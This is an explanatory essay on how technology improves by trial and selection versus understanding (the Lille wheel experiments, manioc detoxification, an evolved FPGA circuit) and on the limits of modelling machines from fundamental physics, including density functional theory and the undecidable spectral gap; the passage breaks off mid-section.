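When the weights are balanced, two equations describe the motion. Gravity pulls a wheel of mass m along a slope of angle θ, and friction F at the rails holds it back. The same friction acts at the radius r of the axle and makes the wheel spin:

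m a = m g sin θ − F

I a ÷ r = F r

Here a is the acceleration and I is the *moment of inertia*, which measures how hard it is to set the wheel spinning. Each weight adds its mass times the square of its distance from the axle. Eliminating F gives

a = g sin θ ÷ (1 + I ÷ (m r²))

In Lille the slope was 14°, and a good wheel took about 25 seconds to roll a metre. A block sliding without friction would have taken less than a second. The wheel was slower because its axle was thin, which made I ÷ (m r²) several hundred, where I is the wheel's moment of inertia, m its mass and r the axle's radius. Nearly all the energy therefore went into spinning. Sliding the weights inwards speeds up a balanced wheel. A weight adds about 33 times as much inertia at the outermost position, 37 centimetres from the centre, as at the innermost, 6.5 centimetres from the centre.

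An unbalanced wheel can be faster still. The wheel starts with one spoke pointing straight up and one pointing downhill. A weight far out on the downhill spoke helps gravity turn the wheel, so it gets moving sooner. A weight far out on the top spoke doesn't help at first, but it has twice as far to fall. Moving either weight outward also adds inertia, so the fastest wheels keep the bottom and uphill weights close to the axle and set one or both of the others a little further out. With the weights in the wrong places, the wheel doesn't roll down at all.

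### Lille

The psychologist Maxime Derex, with Boyd and two other colleagues, published the first version in 2019. They arranged 70 students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials and could see the previous student's last two settings and the speeds they produced. Payment depended partly on how well the next student did, which gave each student a reason to leave a good wheel for the next.

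On the last trial, the wheels of the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour, and those of the fifth averaged 145.7. The fastest possible speed was about 154, so the chains achieved more than 70 per cent of the possible improvement in four handovers. After the trials, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels, five differing in inertia and five in the position of the centre of mass, and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The average score was 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth. Guessing among the three possible answers would have scored 3.3 on average.

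In another 14 chains, students also passed on a short written theory of what made the wheel fast. Speed rose at much the same rate, and understanding barely changed. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and only 6 of the 56 students who inherited one received a theory that covered both inertia and the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels, and did better on the inertia questions but worse on the others. A theory about the centre of mass had the opposite effect. Some students with no theory happened to build only balanced wheels, and their knowledge was uneven in the same way, so the theories probably hurt students' understanding by narrowing what they tried.

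Even without a theory, the students tended to put the centre of mass up and to the right, on the downhill side, where it helps. So they had some useful intuition about the wheel, though their scores didn't improve down the chain.

### Lyon and Gothenburg

The Lyon team, led by François Osiurak, thought the test was at fault. Students could answer "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference", and "no difference" was always wrong. Students who assumed the three answers would be right equally often would have chosen it about three times in ten, and lost those points regardless of what they knew. That would lower scores and make an improvement harder to see.

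In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the team reports that they responded by rebuilding the wheel with a steel axle and writing new tests of 24 questions, each with four possible answers, none of them "no difference". They also tested a control group who had never worked with the wheel. In the results, published in 2021, speed rose along the chain, as it had in Lille, but this time understanding rose too.

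Practice alone seems to account for part of this. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in Lyon who worked on the wheel without inheriting anything also came to understand it better than people who had not used it. In a later experiment, described in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues passed on only partial or degraded information, yet both the wheels and the understanding improved, and the settings gradually converged. The paper attributes the convergence to reasoning, but selection towards a single best wheel could also produce it.

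Högberg and colleagues ran the third version in Gothenburg, with 90 people in 18 chains. Some chains followed the Lille procedure. In others, the experimenter asked people to explain their reasoning as they went, or passed on their two best settings instead of their last two. These changes made little difference. Everyone took the Lille test with the "no difference" answer removed and wrote a theory, which the researchers scored from 0 to 4 for accuracy about inertia and the centre of mass.

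The two measures of understanding gave different results. Test scores had no detectable relationship with wheel speed, and the data were about 23 times more likely if no relationship existed than if one did. Theories scored about one mark higher for every extra 20 metres per hour of wheel speed, and the data were about 26 times more likely if this relationship existed than if it didn't. Theories also improved over the first four generations but were worse in the fifth, probably because those participants knew that nobody would read them.

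Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because people had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing finished ones. Removing the "no difference" answer was not enough to fix the test. The Lille claim that understanding stayed flat rests on this test. If it misses the kind of understanding that people gain by building, a flat score is weak evidence that their understanding did not improve.

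Written theories are also an imperfect measure of understanding. A participant would earn marks for writing "The wheel goes faster when the weights are close to the axis", but may only be describing the fastest wheel so far. Someone can state that empirical rule without knowing why inertia matters. Participants also passed their theories down the chain along with their settings, so someone in the fourth generation could have inherited a better theory just as they could have inherited a better wheel.

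Derex and Boyd had already replied to Osiurak and Reynaud's 2020 article that they had never denied that reasoning plays a role. They claimed only that a technology can improve without its users understanding it any better. The later experiments found that understanding can improve as the wheels get faster. This weakens the Lille evidence for the claim, but the experiments did not show that better understanding made the wheels faster.

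### Taking the physics away

A more direct test is to make understanding impossible and see whether people still improve. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex did this online with 900 people in chains of five. One group adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. A second group adjusted four sliders with the same payoffs but wasn't told about the wheel. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the payoffs at random among the 20,736 settings. Each setting kept the same payoff throughout a chain, but people couldn't use it to predict the payoff of any other setting, so there was no pattern for them to understand.

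The chains with shuffled payoffs still improved. Average earnings, out of a maximum of 40 pence per trial, rose by about 1.3 pence per generation in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second. People tried things and returned to what had paid well, and the next person started from there. This improvement is the clearest evidence from the wheel studies that selection can work without understanding.

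Trial and selection is a slow way to search, though. If each new try is an independent random draw, the chance that it beats the best of n earlier tries is at most 1 in n + 1, which is 1 in 25 after 24 tries. But on a real wheel, good settings are usually near other good settings, so people can follow a trend.

In the first experiment, people whose sliders had the wheel's payoffs earned about 11 pence more per trial than people with shuffled payoffs. Some of this was luck, because people like symmetrical settings and balanced wheels always rolled, whereas only 32 per cent of unbalanced ones did. In a second experiment, Saral and colleagues removed the benefit of symmetry by doubling one of the weights and asking for the slowest wheel that would still reach the bottom. The advantage fell to about 4 pence, and most of it came from the first three generations. After that, a small change in the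 settings could stop the wheel altogether, and a rough idea of what helped was no longer precise enough to guide people.

People who saw the wheel did no better than those who saw only sliders. This is a problem for the technical reasoning account if technical reasoning is meant to be a special way of thinking about physical objects. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, had already complained that the account is unclear about whether technical reasoning is a distinct mental process or ordinary reasoning applied to tools. The slider results favour ordinary reasoning, at least for this task.

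Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, still treats it as an open question whether improvement across generations depends on causal reasoning or only benefits from it. The results with shuffled payoffs suggest that adjusting a fixed design does not depend on it, since improvement continued where causal reasoning could not help. But participants in these experiments could not add a fifth spoke or replace the rails. Saral and colleagues point out that inventing something new often means putting an old device to a new use or combining parts from different fields, which may require more reasoning than adjustment does.

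The experiments may also make selection look weaker than it is. In a chain, one careless person can lose everything the previous four gained, whereas people learning a real craft can learn from many practitioners. Field evidence on such crafts is thin, but Saral and colleagues cite interviews with bow makers among the Hadza of Tanzania, who seem to have a limited understanding of how a bow's features affect its efficiency.

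### Theories that persist

If rough ideas help people at the start, inheriting a good theory should help more. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*. They gave 160 people one of four theories about the wheel and gave another 40 none. After five trials and a final choice of setting, everyone wrote down what they now believed.

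| Theory | Held it at the end, having received it | Held it at the end, having received none |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (inertia and centre of mass) | 45% | 0% |
| Inertia only | 63% | 43% |
| Centre of mass only | 45% | 18% |
| Misleading | 30% | 0% |

The misleading theory was that the horizontal weights should be closer to the axle than the vertical ones. Nobody in the group without a theory ended up believing this, but almost a third of those who had read it did, despite five trials with accurate feedback. All the groups kept exploring, trying nearly five different wheels in their five trials, but people mostly tried wheels that fitted their theory, so they seldom saw evidence against it.

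People who received a correct theory built faster wheels than those without a theory, and so did people who knew only about inertia. The misleading theory appeared to slow improvement but didn't stop it, because people with a wrong idea about the horizontal weights could still make many small gains.

Derex and colleagues describe how designers of early aircraft gas turbines attached each blade to the turbine disc close to the part of the blade that sat in the hot exhaust. Heat passed into the disc, so engineers had to make the disc from a steel that was dense, expensive and less reliable than the alternatives. Almost ten years passed before anyone solved the problem by moving the attachment further from the heat. Engineers kept improving the turbines during that time without questioning the arbitrary choice of where to attach the blades.

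### Manioc

Defenders of the cultural niche hypothesis often cite manioc as a case in which copying protects people from their own reasoning. Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root from South America. Bitter varieties contain *linamarin*, a compound that releases cyanide when the plant's cells break and an enzyme from the root reaches it.

Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp and separate it into liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the solids for about two days before baking them. Grating mixes the enzyme with the linamarin, and waiting gives the enzyme time to act. Washing removes much of what dissolves, and heat drives off the hydrogen cyanide, which boils at 26 °C. Boiling a whole root is much less effective because the heat destroys the enzyme while a lot of linamarin is still inside.

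In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich argues that cooks could not easily learn this from experience. Boiling removes most of the bitterness and prevents immediate sickness, but the effects of low doses of cyanide can take years to appear. A cook who skipped the two-day wait would save a lot of work and see no harm. Cooks who reasoned carefully from the visible results would adopt a dangerous shortcut, while a family that copied its elders without asking why would be safer.

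Portuguese traders took manioc from Brazil to Africa in the sixteenth century, but not the Amazonian method of processing it. Some African communities developed effective methods of their own, often by soaking the roots for several days. Some people who eat insufficiently processed roots and little protein develop *konzo*, a sudden and permanent paralysis of the legs. In Bandundu, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, a new paved road to Kinshasa turned manioc into a cash crop. Families who used to soak the roots for three days cut the time to as little as one, and Thorkild Tylleskär and colleagues linked the shorter soaking to outbreaks of konzo. In northern Mozambique, more than 1,000 people developed the disease during a drought in 1981. The roots contained more cyanide than usual, and hungry families had shortened the processing.

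Nobody recorded how the Amazonian method arose. Severe cyanide poisoning sets in within hours, and a bitter taste is an immediate warning, so early cooks had quick feedback on at least some of the steps and may have reasoned about them. The African outbreaks are better evidence for a narrower claim, that people who know only the procedure cannot tell which step they can safely skip when they are short of time.

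### A circuit that nobody designed

A computer program can carry out selection with no understanding. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used one to produce an electronic circuit on a 100-cell corner of a *field-programmable gate array*, a chip whose connections software can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits set the connections, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible circuits.

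The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, giving a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the cycles, but Thompson didn't provide one. The cells react within billionths of a second, while a cycle of even the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, so it was not obvious that 100 cells could do the job.

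The program started with 50 random strings of bits. It loaded each one onto the chip, played the tones for about five seconds, and scored it by how far apart the two output voltages were. It then bred the next 50 strings mainly from the high scorers, mixing their bits and flipping a few at random. After two or three weeks and several thousand generations, the chip separated the tones almost perfectly.

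Thompson found that only about a third of the cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them at a fixed value. They were probably influencing their neighbours through the power supply or stray electromagnetic coupling. Digital designers work hard to keep such effects out of their circuits, but the program selected for anything that raised the score, including these effects. In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell published a long analysis that only partly explained the circuit.

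The circuit depended on details that nobody had chosen. It worked less well when Thompson loaded the same bits into another corner of the same chip, where the cells were nominally identical. It also got worse outside a range of about 10 °C, roughly the range the laboratory had gone through during the search. In later work, he tested each candidate on several chips at once, each held at a different temperature, and obtained a circuit that worked across a much wider range. He did not first have to work out why the original circuit was fragile.

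### When selection works

These cases suggest that selection needs quick trials, visible results, failures that people can survive, and a goal that doesn't change. Thompson's search took roughly 200,000 trials at five seconds each, and at one trial a day it would have taken more than 500 years. Improving the wheel took only 25 trials per chain because it had few settings and people already had some idea where to look. Even partial understanding can therefore make up for a shortage of trials.

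Selection probably fails least noticeably when results are hard to see. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions and hinders cumulative cultural evolution* reports from earlier theory and experiments that copying successful solutions brings a population close to the best one when payoffs are immediate and accurate, but improvement slows when payoffs are noisy or delayed. Mine owners in Cornwall solved part of this problem by publishing each engine's duty, but cooks had no comparable measure of the cyanide left in a meal. Selection also acts only on what somebody measures. Thompson's score did not reflect performance in a warmer room until he tested at several temperatures.

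When a wheel fails to roll, its builder loses only one attempt, but a steam boiler that failed could kill people. In 1803 one of Trevithick's high-pressure engines exploded at Greenwich and killed four men. He then fitted his boilers with further safety devices. Engineers did learn from boiler explosions, but nobody would accept learning about airliners or nuclear reactors that way, so engineers must find most of their faults before the first full-scale failure.

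People seem to recognise the importance of a stable target when they teach. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants more often passed on procedures when their environment was stable. When it varied, they tended to pass on what was worth aiming for and what caused what. A procedure is easier to learn, but it can stop working when conditions change, as the manioc farmers found during the drought. If the goal became to make the Lille wheel roll slowly, someone who had only copied it would have to begin the search again, whereas someone who understood inertia would know to slide the weights outwards. John Wentworth, a writer on LessWrong, uses the same wheel to argue that the effort put into a theory helps with later problems.

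## Can a machine be modelled from its fundamental physics?

Thompson's program and the students in Lille both worked from results, with little or no theory. The opposite approach would start from the most basic laws of physics, describe every particle in a machine and calculate what the machine will do. This would require no trials, but nobody designs machines this way. The calculation might be too big for any computer people could build, which would be a practical limit. There would be a limit in principle if some of the machine's behaviour did not follow from the laws governing its particles, or followed in a way that no calculation could trace. Evidence of a practical limit does not show that there is a limit in principle.

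### An airliner without quarks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, points out in his 2008 essay *Reductionism* that a program modelling the airflow around a Boeing 747 may not represent quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, even though the aircraft is made of quarks and electrons. Physicists apply the same fundamental theory to a 747 as to gold nuclei colliding in an accelerator. But programmers leave the particles out because a model that included them would take far too long to run and would need more memory than all the world's computers have.

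An empty 747 weighs about 180 tonnes and contains roughly 3 × 10³² quarks. Storing a single bit for each quark would have taken more than a hundred billion times the world's digital storage in 2007, which Martin Hilbert and Priscila López later estimated at about 2.4 × 10²¹ bits.

Yudkowsky argues that a particle-level model of an aircraft, if anyone could run it, would predict the flight better than an aerodynamic model does. No part of it would represent a wing, but someone studying it could work out where the wings were. His reductionism is mostly the denial that lift and wings are extra causes in the laws of physics, on top of the particles. He holds that levels of description belong to people's models, and that the aircraft itself has only the most basic level.

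Yudkowsky tells of a man, apparently a former naval gunner, who insisted that relativity gives the wrong answer for artillery shells because things at that speed obey Newton's laws instead. Yudkowsky replied that relativity would always be more accurate, though the calculation might take too long. For a shell travelling 20 kilometres at 800 metres per second, the two theories differ by something like a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. Gunners can use Newton's laws because this difference is too small to matter, not because shells obey different laws from faster objects.

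The claim about better predictions assumes that the starting state can be measured. Predicting a particular flight with a particle model would require the initial positions and motions of 10³² particles, which nobody could measure. A perfect particle model with a badly measured starting state could do worse than a good aerodynamic one.

The writer David Chapman criticizes reduction in *Reductio ad reductionem*, on his website Meaningness, arguing that scientists often cannot define the terms of one level in the terms of the level below. Biologists have no exact definition of a cell, let alone a chemical one. A red blood cell has no DNA and cannot reproduce, while a mitochondrion, only part of a cell, has its own DNA and membrane and does reproduce. Under an exact chemical definition, removing molecules from a cell one at a time would at some point turn it into a non-cell, and it is hard to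 see what that could mean.

Chapman also objects that levels have "patchy holes" through which lower levels show. Chemists cannot work out a molecule's colour from its atoms taken separately, because the colour depends on electrons spread over the whole molecule. Explaining why gold is yellow also requires relativity, because some of its electrons move at more than half the speed of light. Lower levels can also depend on higher ones. A reaction in a living cell depends on enzymes, which depend on the state of the cell, which depends on signals from the rest of the body. A complete model of the reaction would have to include the whole organism and its surroundings.

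Yudkowsky would expect a 747 simulated with the particle model to fly like the real one, and Chapman doesn't predict otherwise. Chapman grants that such a simulation may be possible in principle, although he suspects that some of the obstacles are obstacles in principle too, and he considers the matter irrelevant to how people reason in practice. Both would recommend that Boeing use the aerodynamic model. Of the three claims called reductionism, they agree on the one about method and have no clear disagreement on the one about what aircraft consist of. Chapman's main target is the third, that a theory is rational only if it reduces to physics, which Yudkowsky does not claim in his essay.

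Chapman's point about definitions matters less for simulating a machine than for deriving a theory. The wing structure of a 747 continues through the fuselage, so there is no exact list of the atoms in the wing. A particle simulation would not need one, but anyone deriving a general law about wings from particle physics would have to invent a definition of "wing" in terms of particles. The point about holes is a more practical warning, because a builder working at one level may have to account for something at another.

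### The exponential wall

For nearly everything a chemist or an engineer cares about, nuclei behave as single heavy particles, so a low-level model can leave out quarks and include only nuclei and electrons. Their behaviour is described by the Schrödinger equation, which physicists have had since 1926. Walter Kohn, who shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, used his Nobel lecture, *Electronic structure of matter* (1999), to explain why the equation is so hard to use.

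The equation's solution is a *wave function*, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons. One electron has three coordinates, so N electrons have 3N. To describe the wave function, a chemist has to choose enough adjustable numbers, or parameters, to capture how it varies along every coordinate in combination with all the others. If each coordinate needs p parameters, the total is

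M = p³ᴺ

Kohn guessed that p lies between 3 and 10. This is manageable for a hydrogen molecule, which has two electrons and so six coordinates. Symmetry removes one coordinate, leaving between about 240 and 100,000 parameters. Clever choices reduce that number much further. In 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge used no more than 13 parameters to calculate that pulling the molecule apart takes 4.70 electronvolts, compared with a measured 4.75.

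The total then grows exponentially with the number of electrons, a problem Kohn called the "exponential wall". With p = 3 and a computer that can handle a billion parameters, the limit is six electrons, which Kohn thought ingenuity might raise to about 20. A molecule of the refrigerant isobutane has 34 electrons and would need about 5 × 10⁴⁸ parameters. A hundred electrons, roughly the number in a molecule of caffeine, would need 3³⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ protons and neutrons in the observable universe. (Kohn's lecture prints 10¹⁵⁰, but he asked readers to take only the rough size seriously.)

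The accuracy of an approximate wave function also falls exponentially as a system grows. Kohn imagined a set of separate ten-electron molecules and an approximate wave function that is 99 per cent right for each. The accuracy for the whole set is the product of the accuracies for its members, so it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, for 100 molecules and about 0.00004 for 1,000. Kohn concluded that the wave function is not a legitimate scientific concept for more than about a thousand electrons, because nobody could calculate it or write it down.

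This limit is practical, though extreme. It applies to finding the whole wave function, and it doesn't rule out a shorter way to calculate the few things people want to know, such as a molecule's energy, which is a single number. Kohn pointed out that some wave functions that are hopelessly wrong by his test still give very accurate energies. It is hard to tell in advance which ones will.

### A shorter route through the density

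Kohn's own shorter method is *density functional theory*. It replaces the wave function with the electron density n, the amount of negative charge at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are.

It is surprising that so little information could be enough. In 1964 Kohn and Pierre Hohenberg proved that it is, for a system in its *ground state*, the state of lowest energy. Suppose that two different arrangements of nuclei, which pull on the electrons with potentials v₁ and v₂, produced the same density n. The ground state of either system would have more than the minimum energy if one put it in the other system. Writing this down both ways round gives

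E₁ < E₂ + ∫ (v₁ − v₂) n dr

E₂ < E₁ + ∫ (v₂ − v₁) n dr

Adding the two inequalities cancels the integrals and leaves E₁ + E₂ < E₁ + E₂, which is impossible. So each density belongs to only one potential. The potential and the number of electrons fix the Schrödinger equation, and therefore everything that follows from it.

The next year Kohn and Lu Sham turned this into a method. They wrote the energy as

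E = T + V + U + E_xc

T is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that do not interact but have the same density as the real ones. V is their attraction to the nuclei, and U is their repulsion if their charge is treated as a smooth cloud. E_xc, the *exchange-correlation functional*, covers everything else, mainly the tendency of real electrons to stay apart. A functional takes a whole function, in this case the density everywhere, and returns one number. The computer guesses a density, calculates the forces on the imaginary electrons, solves an equation for each of them to get a new density, and repeats this until the density stops changing. The time this takes grows roughly as the square or cube of the number of atoms.

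Hohenberg and Kohn moved the hard part of the problem into one term, E_xc. The theory is exact if E_xc is exact, but nobody has a usable form of it. It is defined by searching all the wave functions that have a given density for the one with the lowest energy of motion and repulsion. But that search brings back all 3N coordinates and the exponential wall. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that a fast, general way of computing the functional would also solve problems that theorists believe are hard even for a quantum computer.

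Chemists therefore use approximations. The simplest treats the electrons at each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas of the same density. This ought to work only where the density changes slowly, which it seldom does in an atom. Kohn reported that it nonetheless gives the lengths of chemical bonds to within about 1 per cent, although the energy needed to break a molecule up is typically wrong by 10 to 20 per cent. Theorists later found part of the reason it works better than expected. Chemists now have hundreds of approximations and often choose between them by checking which did best on similar problems. A calculation from "first principles" therefore depends on something much closer to an empirical rule.

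### Functionals learned from data

Some researchers now train a neural network to supply the missing term. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, a functional from Microsoft. Its current version learned from about 400,000 energy differences, most of which came from computationally demanding wave-function calculations on small molecules. The team then used the results for larger molecules.

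On a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, Skala has a weighted average error of 2.80 kilocalories per mole. The best *hybrid* functional in the comparison has an error of 3.23. Hybrid functionals calculate part of the exchange energy directly and take three to six times as much computation to evaluate. Chemists usually want errors below about 1, because at room temperature an error of 1 in a reaction's energy barrier changes its predicted speed about fivefold. Skala meets that standard for the energy needed to break up most small molecules, but not across the whole collection.

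Skala also seems to have learned some physics that its designers did not build in. Electrons move faster when they avoid one another, so one component of E_xc must be positive. A version trained only on the energy needed to break molecules apart mostly violated this rule. The version trained on all the data obeyed it for the atoms the team checked.

In *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026) applied Skala unchanged to solids, although it had been trained only on molecules and atoms. For 15 materials, it predicted the band gap, which largely determines whether a material conducts electricity, about as well as common hybrid functionals do. But its predicted spacing between atoms in crystals was consistently too small.

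Trushin and Kühne (2026), in *Beyond the Ground State*, tested Skala on excited molecules. In a *singlet* excited state the two unpaired electrons have opposite spins, and in a *triplet* their spins are parallel. For 12 small molecules, Skala's average error was 0.17 electronvolts for singlets and 0.06 for triplets. None of three conventional functionals had an average error below 0.41 for singlets or 0.26 for triplets. But an older hybrid, PBE0, was twice as accurate as Skala on the difference between the singlet and triplet energies, because its errors were similar for both states and cancelled out.

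Another group kept more of the known physics in its functional. Most standard functionals wrongly predict that carbon monoxide settles in the hollows between the atoms of a platinum surface, whereas experiments find it on top of single atoms. Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, built their functional from exact rules about how the energy must behave and data on molecules and metals. It predicted the right position even after they removed all the data on solid platinum and its surfaces from the training set. Such details matter to industry because, according to Abdallah and colleagues, the choice of functional can change the predicted rate of ammonia synthesis by a factor of up to a hundred.

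These advances have weakened the old trade-off between accuracy and computing time. The hardest cases remain unsolved, including materials whose electrons are so strongly correlated that accurate reference calculations are out of reach. A machine also contains vastly more atoms than a molecule. Even a cube of aluminium one micrometre across contains about 6 × 10¹⁰ atoms. If a calculation on 1,000 atoms took an hour and the time grew as the cube of the number of atoms, the calculation for this piece of aluminium would take more than 10¹⁹ years. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of atoms, it would still take nearly 7,000 years.

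### A question that no algorithm can answer

None of this shows that a large enough computer would fail. Establishing a limit in principle requires a proof, and Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) gave one in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* for a question that physicists care about a great deal.

The systems are square grids of quantum particles in which each particle affects only its neighbours, in the same way everywhere. The *spectral gap* is the difference in energy between the ground state and the next state up. A system is *gapped* if it has only one ground state and the gap stays above some fixed size however large the grid becomes. It is *gapless* if the possible energies form a continuous range starting at the ground state. Whether a material is gapped or gapless determines much of its behaviour at low temperature, and a change of phase can occur where a gap closes.

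Cubitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can take a description of the forces between neighbours and always determine which kind of system it is. They did this by hiding a computer in the grid. In 1936 Alan Turing had proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. The proof about the spectral gap connects the two questions in three steps:

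1. They chose forces for which the ground state contains a record of every step of a computation, and added a small energy cost if the computation stops.
2. That cost is too small to notice in a large grid. So they added a layer of tiles whose edges must match, which forces a pattern of squares of ever larger sizes, and each square carries its own copy of the computation. If the program stops, the number of squares that pay the cost grows with the area of the grid.
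3. They joined this to a system they already knew to be gapless, in such a way that the whole is gapped if the program stops and gapless if it does not.

Anyone who could always tell gapped systems from gapless ones could therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. The forces on each particle determine whether a system is gapped, but no general procedure can derive the answer from them. This distinction matters for arguments about reductionism, because people often treat "the parts determine the whole" and "one could calculate the whole from the parts" as the same claim.

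A machine, however, is finite. The energies of any finite grid are the solutions of a finite set of equations, and a computer with enough time and memory could find them to any accuracy. Only the question about grids of unlimited size is undecidable. For an actual piece of metal, the obstacle is again that the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of particles. Even a 10 by 10 grid of particles with two states each has about 10³⁰ joint states.

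The proof does bear indirectly on finite systems. Physicists often simulate small samples of increasing size and extrapolate. Cubitt and colleagues showed that some of their grids look gapless as they grow, until a large gap suddenly appears at a certain size. No algorithm can calculate that size in general, so no method of extrapolation can be reliable for every conceivable material.

It is doubtful whether any actual material behaves like this. Cubitt and colleagues describe their models as highly artificial, with a huge number of possible states for each particle, and say they do not know whether the result survives small changes to the forces. For a later version of the proof, which uses a single line of particles, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) found in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* that an arbitrarily small extra term makes the question decidable.

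In that version, special markers cut the line into segments, and each segment lowers the energy by a tiny amount that shrinks very fast as the segment gets longer. The extra term raises the energy by a small fixed amount for every marker. Beyond a certain segment length, the increase outweighs the reduction, so a computer only needs to check lines up to that length. No manufacturer could keep a disturbance like this extra term out of a real material. The original grid uses tiles instead of markers, so this argument does not directly apply to it.

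### What the physicists dispute

Long before that proof, physicists were arguing about whether the laws of particles are enough. Philip Anderson, who worked on the physics of solids, made the classic statement in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that the same fundamental laws control all matter, including our minds and bodies, and thought that most active scientists agreed. But he denied that one can therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He wrote that this hope breaks down when it meets the "twin difficulties of scale and complexity". New properties appear at each new level of complexity, and he thought the research needed to understand them was as fundamental as any other.

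One of Anderson's examples was the shape of molecules. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top, and the laws of physics do not favour either way up. It therefore flips back and forth tens of billions of times a second, and its true ground state is an equal mixture of both orientations. The laws also allow a sugar molecule to exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but it is so much bigger that it practically never flips, and the sugar in living things is nearly all of one hand. A theorist who looked only for the ground state of the equations would miss the handedness that chemists observe. Once someone knows what to look for, though, the same equations explain why small molecules flip and large ones do not. The example supports Anderson's claim that new levels require new ideas, but it gives no reason to think that the laws are incomplete.

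In his lecture *Mesoscopic Protection* (2000), Robert Laughlin, who shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics, discussed collective effects so exact that physicists use them to measure fundamental constants. He rejected the common assumption that such effects follow deductively from the microscopic laws. He described them as "protected" by principles of large-scale organisation and independent of microscopic details. He and David Pines made a similar case in an article the same year.

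In the quantum Hall effect, a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field at low temperature can have a resistance of 25,812.8 ohms divided by a whole number, regardless of impurities in the sample. Klaus von Klitzing discovered this by experiment in 1980, and no theorist had predicted that the values would be exact. Laughlin explained them the following year with an argument from quantum mechanics that barely mentions the details of the sample. A result that follows from quantum mechanics for almost any arrangement of atoms still follows from quantum mechanics. His claim that the details are irrelevant holds up well, and experiment did come first, but the claim that nobody can deduce such effects is wrong.

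Steven Weinberg, a particle physicist, was the best-known defender of the other side. His argument with Anderson was partly about money. Weinberg campaigned for the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge American accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993, and Anderson testified against it. In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), Weinberg pointed out that if you keep asking why things are as they are, the explanations lead from biology to chemistry to physics and converge on a few simple laws. He offered this as a view of nature, not as advice on how to do research, and he did not expect particle physics to help chemists much. On that reading, he and Anderson could both be right, and they really disagreed about which research deserved to be called fundamental.

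The cosmologist George Ellis argued in 2005 that the claim that everything, including human emotions, reduces to physics is unprovable and predicts nothing. Gentile (2006), in *Physics, reductionism, and the real world*, replied that reduction has worked every time anyone has been able to test it, and that no experiment suggests a dividing line beyond which it fails. This is a fair inference, but exact calculations grow exponentially with the number of particles, so the detailed tests come from small systems, and applying the result to aircraft and brains is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is still much more likely to be right than the alternative, because a critic would have to say where the known laws stop applying, and Anderson, Laughlin and Ellis do not identify a machine in which they do.

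In *Has Reductionism Run its Course?* (2019), the theoretical physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that the debate confuses taking things apart into smaller things with deriving one theory from another. The two have often gone together, as when atomic physics explained chemistry, but they need not. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism yields the older laws of electricity and magnetism without dividing anything into parts. General relativity improves on Newton's theory of gravity where speeds are high or gravity is strong, not specifically at small distances. Hossenfelder drew this distinction to question whether physicists should look for the next fundamental theory by building bigger colliders.

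Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *What is Reductionism?* (2020), on her blog Backreaction, that the parts of a system determine how it works, and that this is as well established as any scientific fact. She adds that the theory connecting the parts to the whole is, more often than not, too complicated to be useful.

Her distinction matters to engineers because it means a fundamental theory does not have to be a low-level model. An engineer designing a mobile phone aerial solves Maxwell's equations directly, on a grid with cells a fraction of a millimetre across, and can predict well how the aerial will radiate. These equations are as fundamental as any in classical physics, but the model contains no electrons, and the engineer still has to look up the conductivity of copper in a table.

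## Why can builders leave out the low-level physics, and when does it matter again?

Engineers want to leave the particles out of a model of an aerial or an airliner because including them would take too much computation. The designs still work, partly because large numbers of particles average out and most microscopic details have no effect at large scale. Engineers can also measure what they can't calculate and design parts to tolerate small disturbances. Each of these depends on assumptions, and the low-level physics matters again when one of those assumptions fails.

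### Averaging

A litre of air at room temperature and ordinary pressure contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Nobody can predict when one of them will hit the wall of a bottle, but the pressure on the wall is steady. If the molecules move almost independently, the number N in any particular litre of an open room varies by about √N, so the relative variation is

√N ÷ N = 1 ÷ √N ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹²

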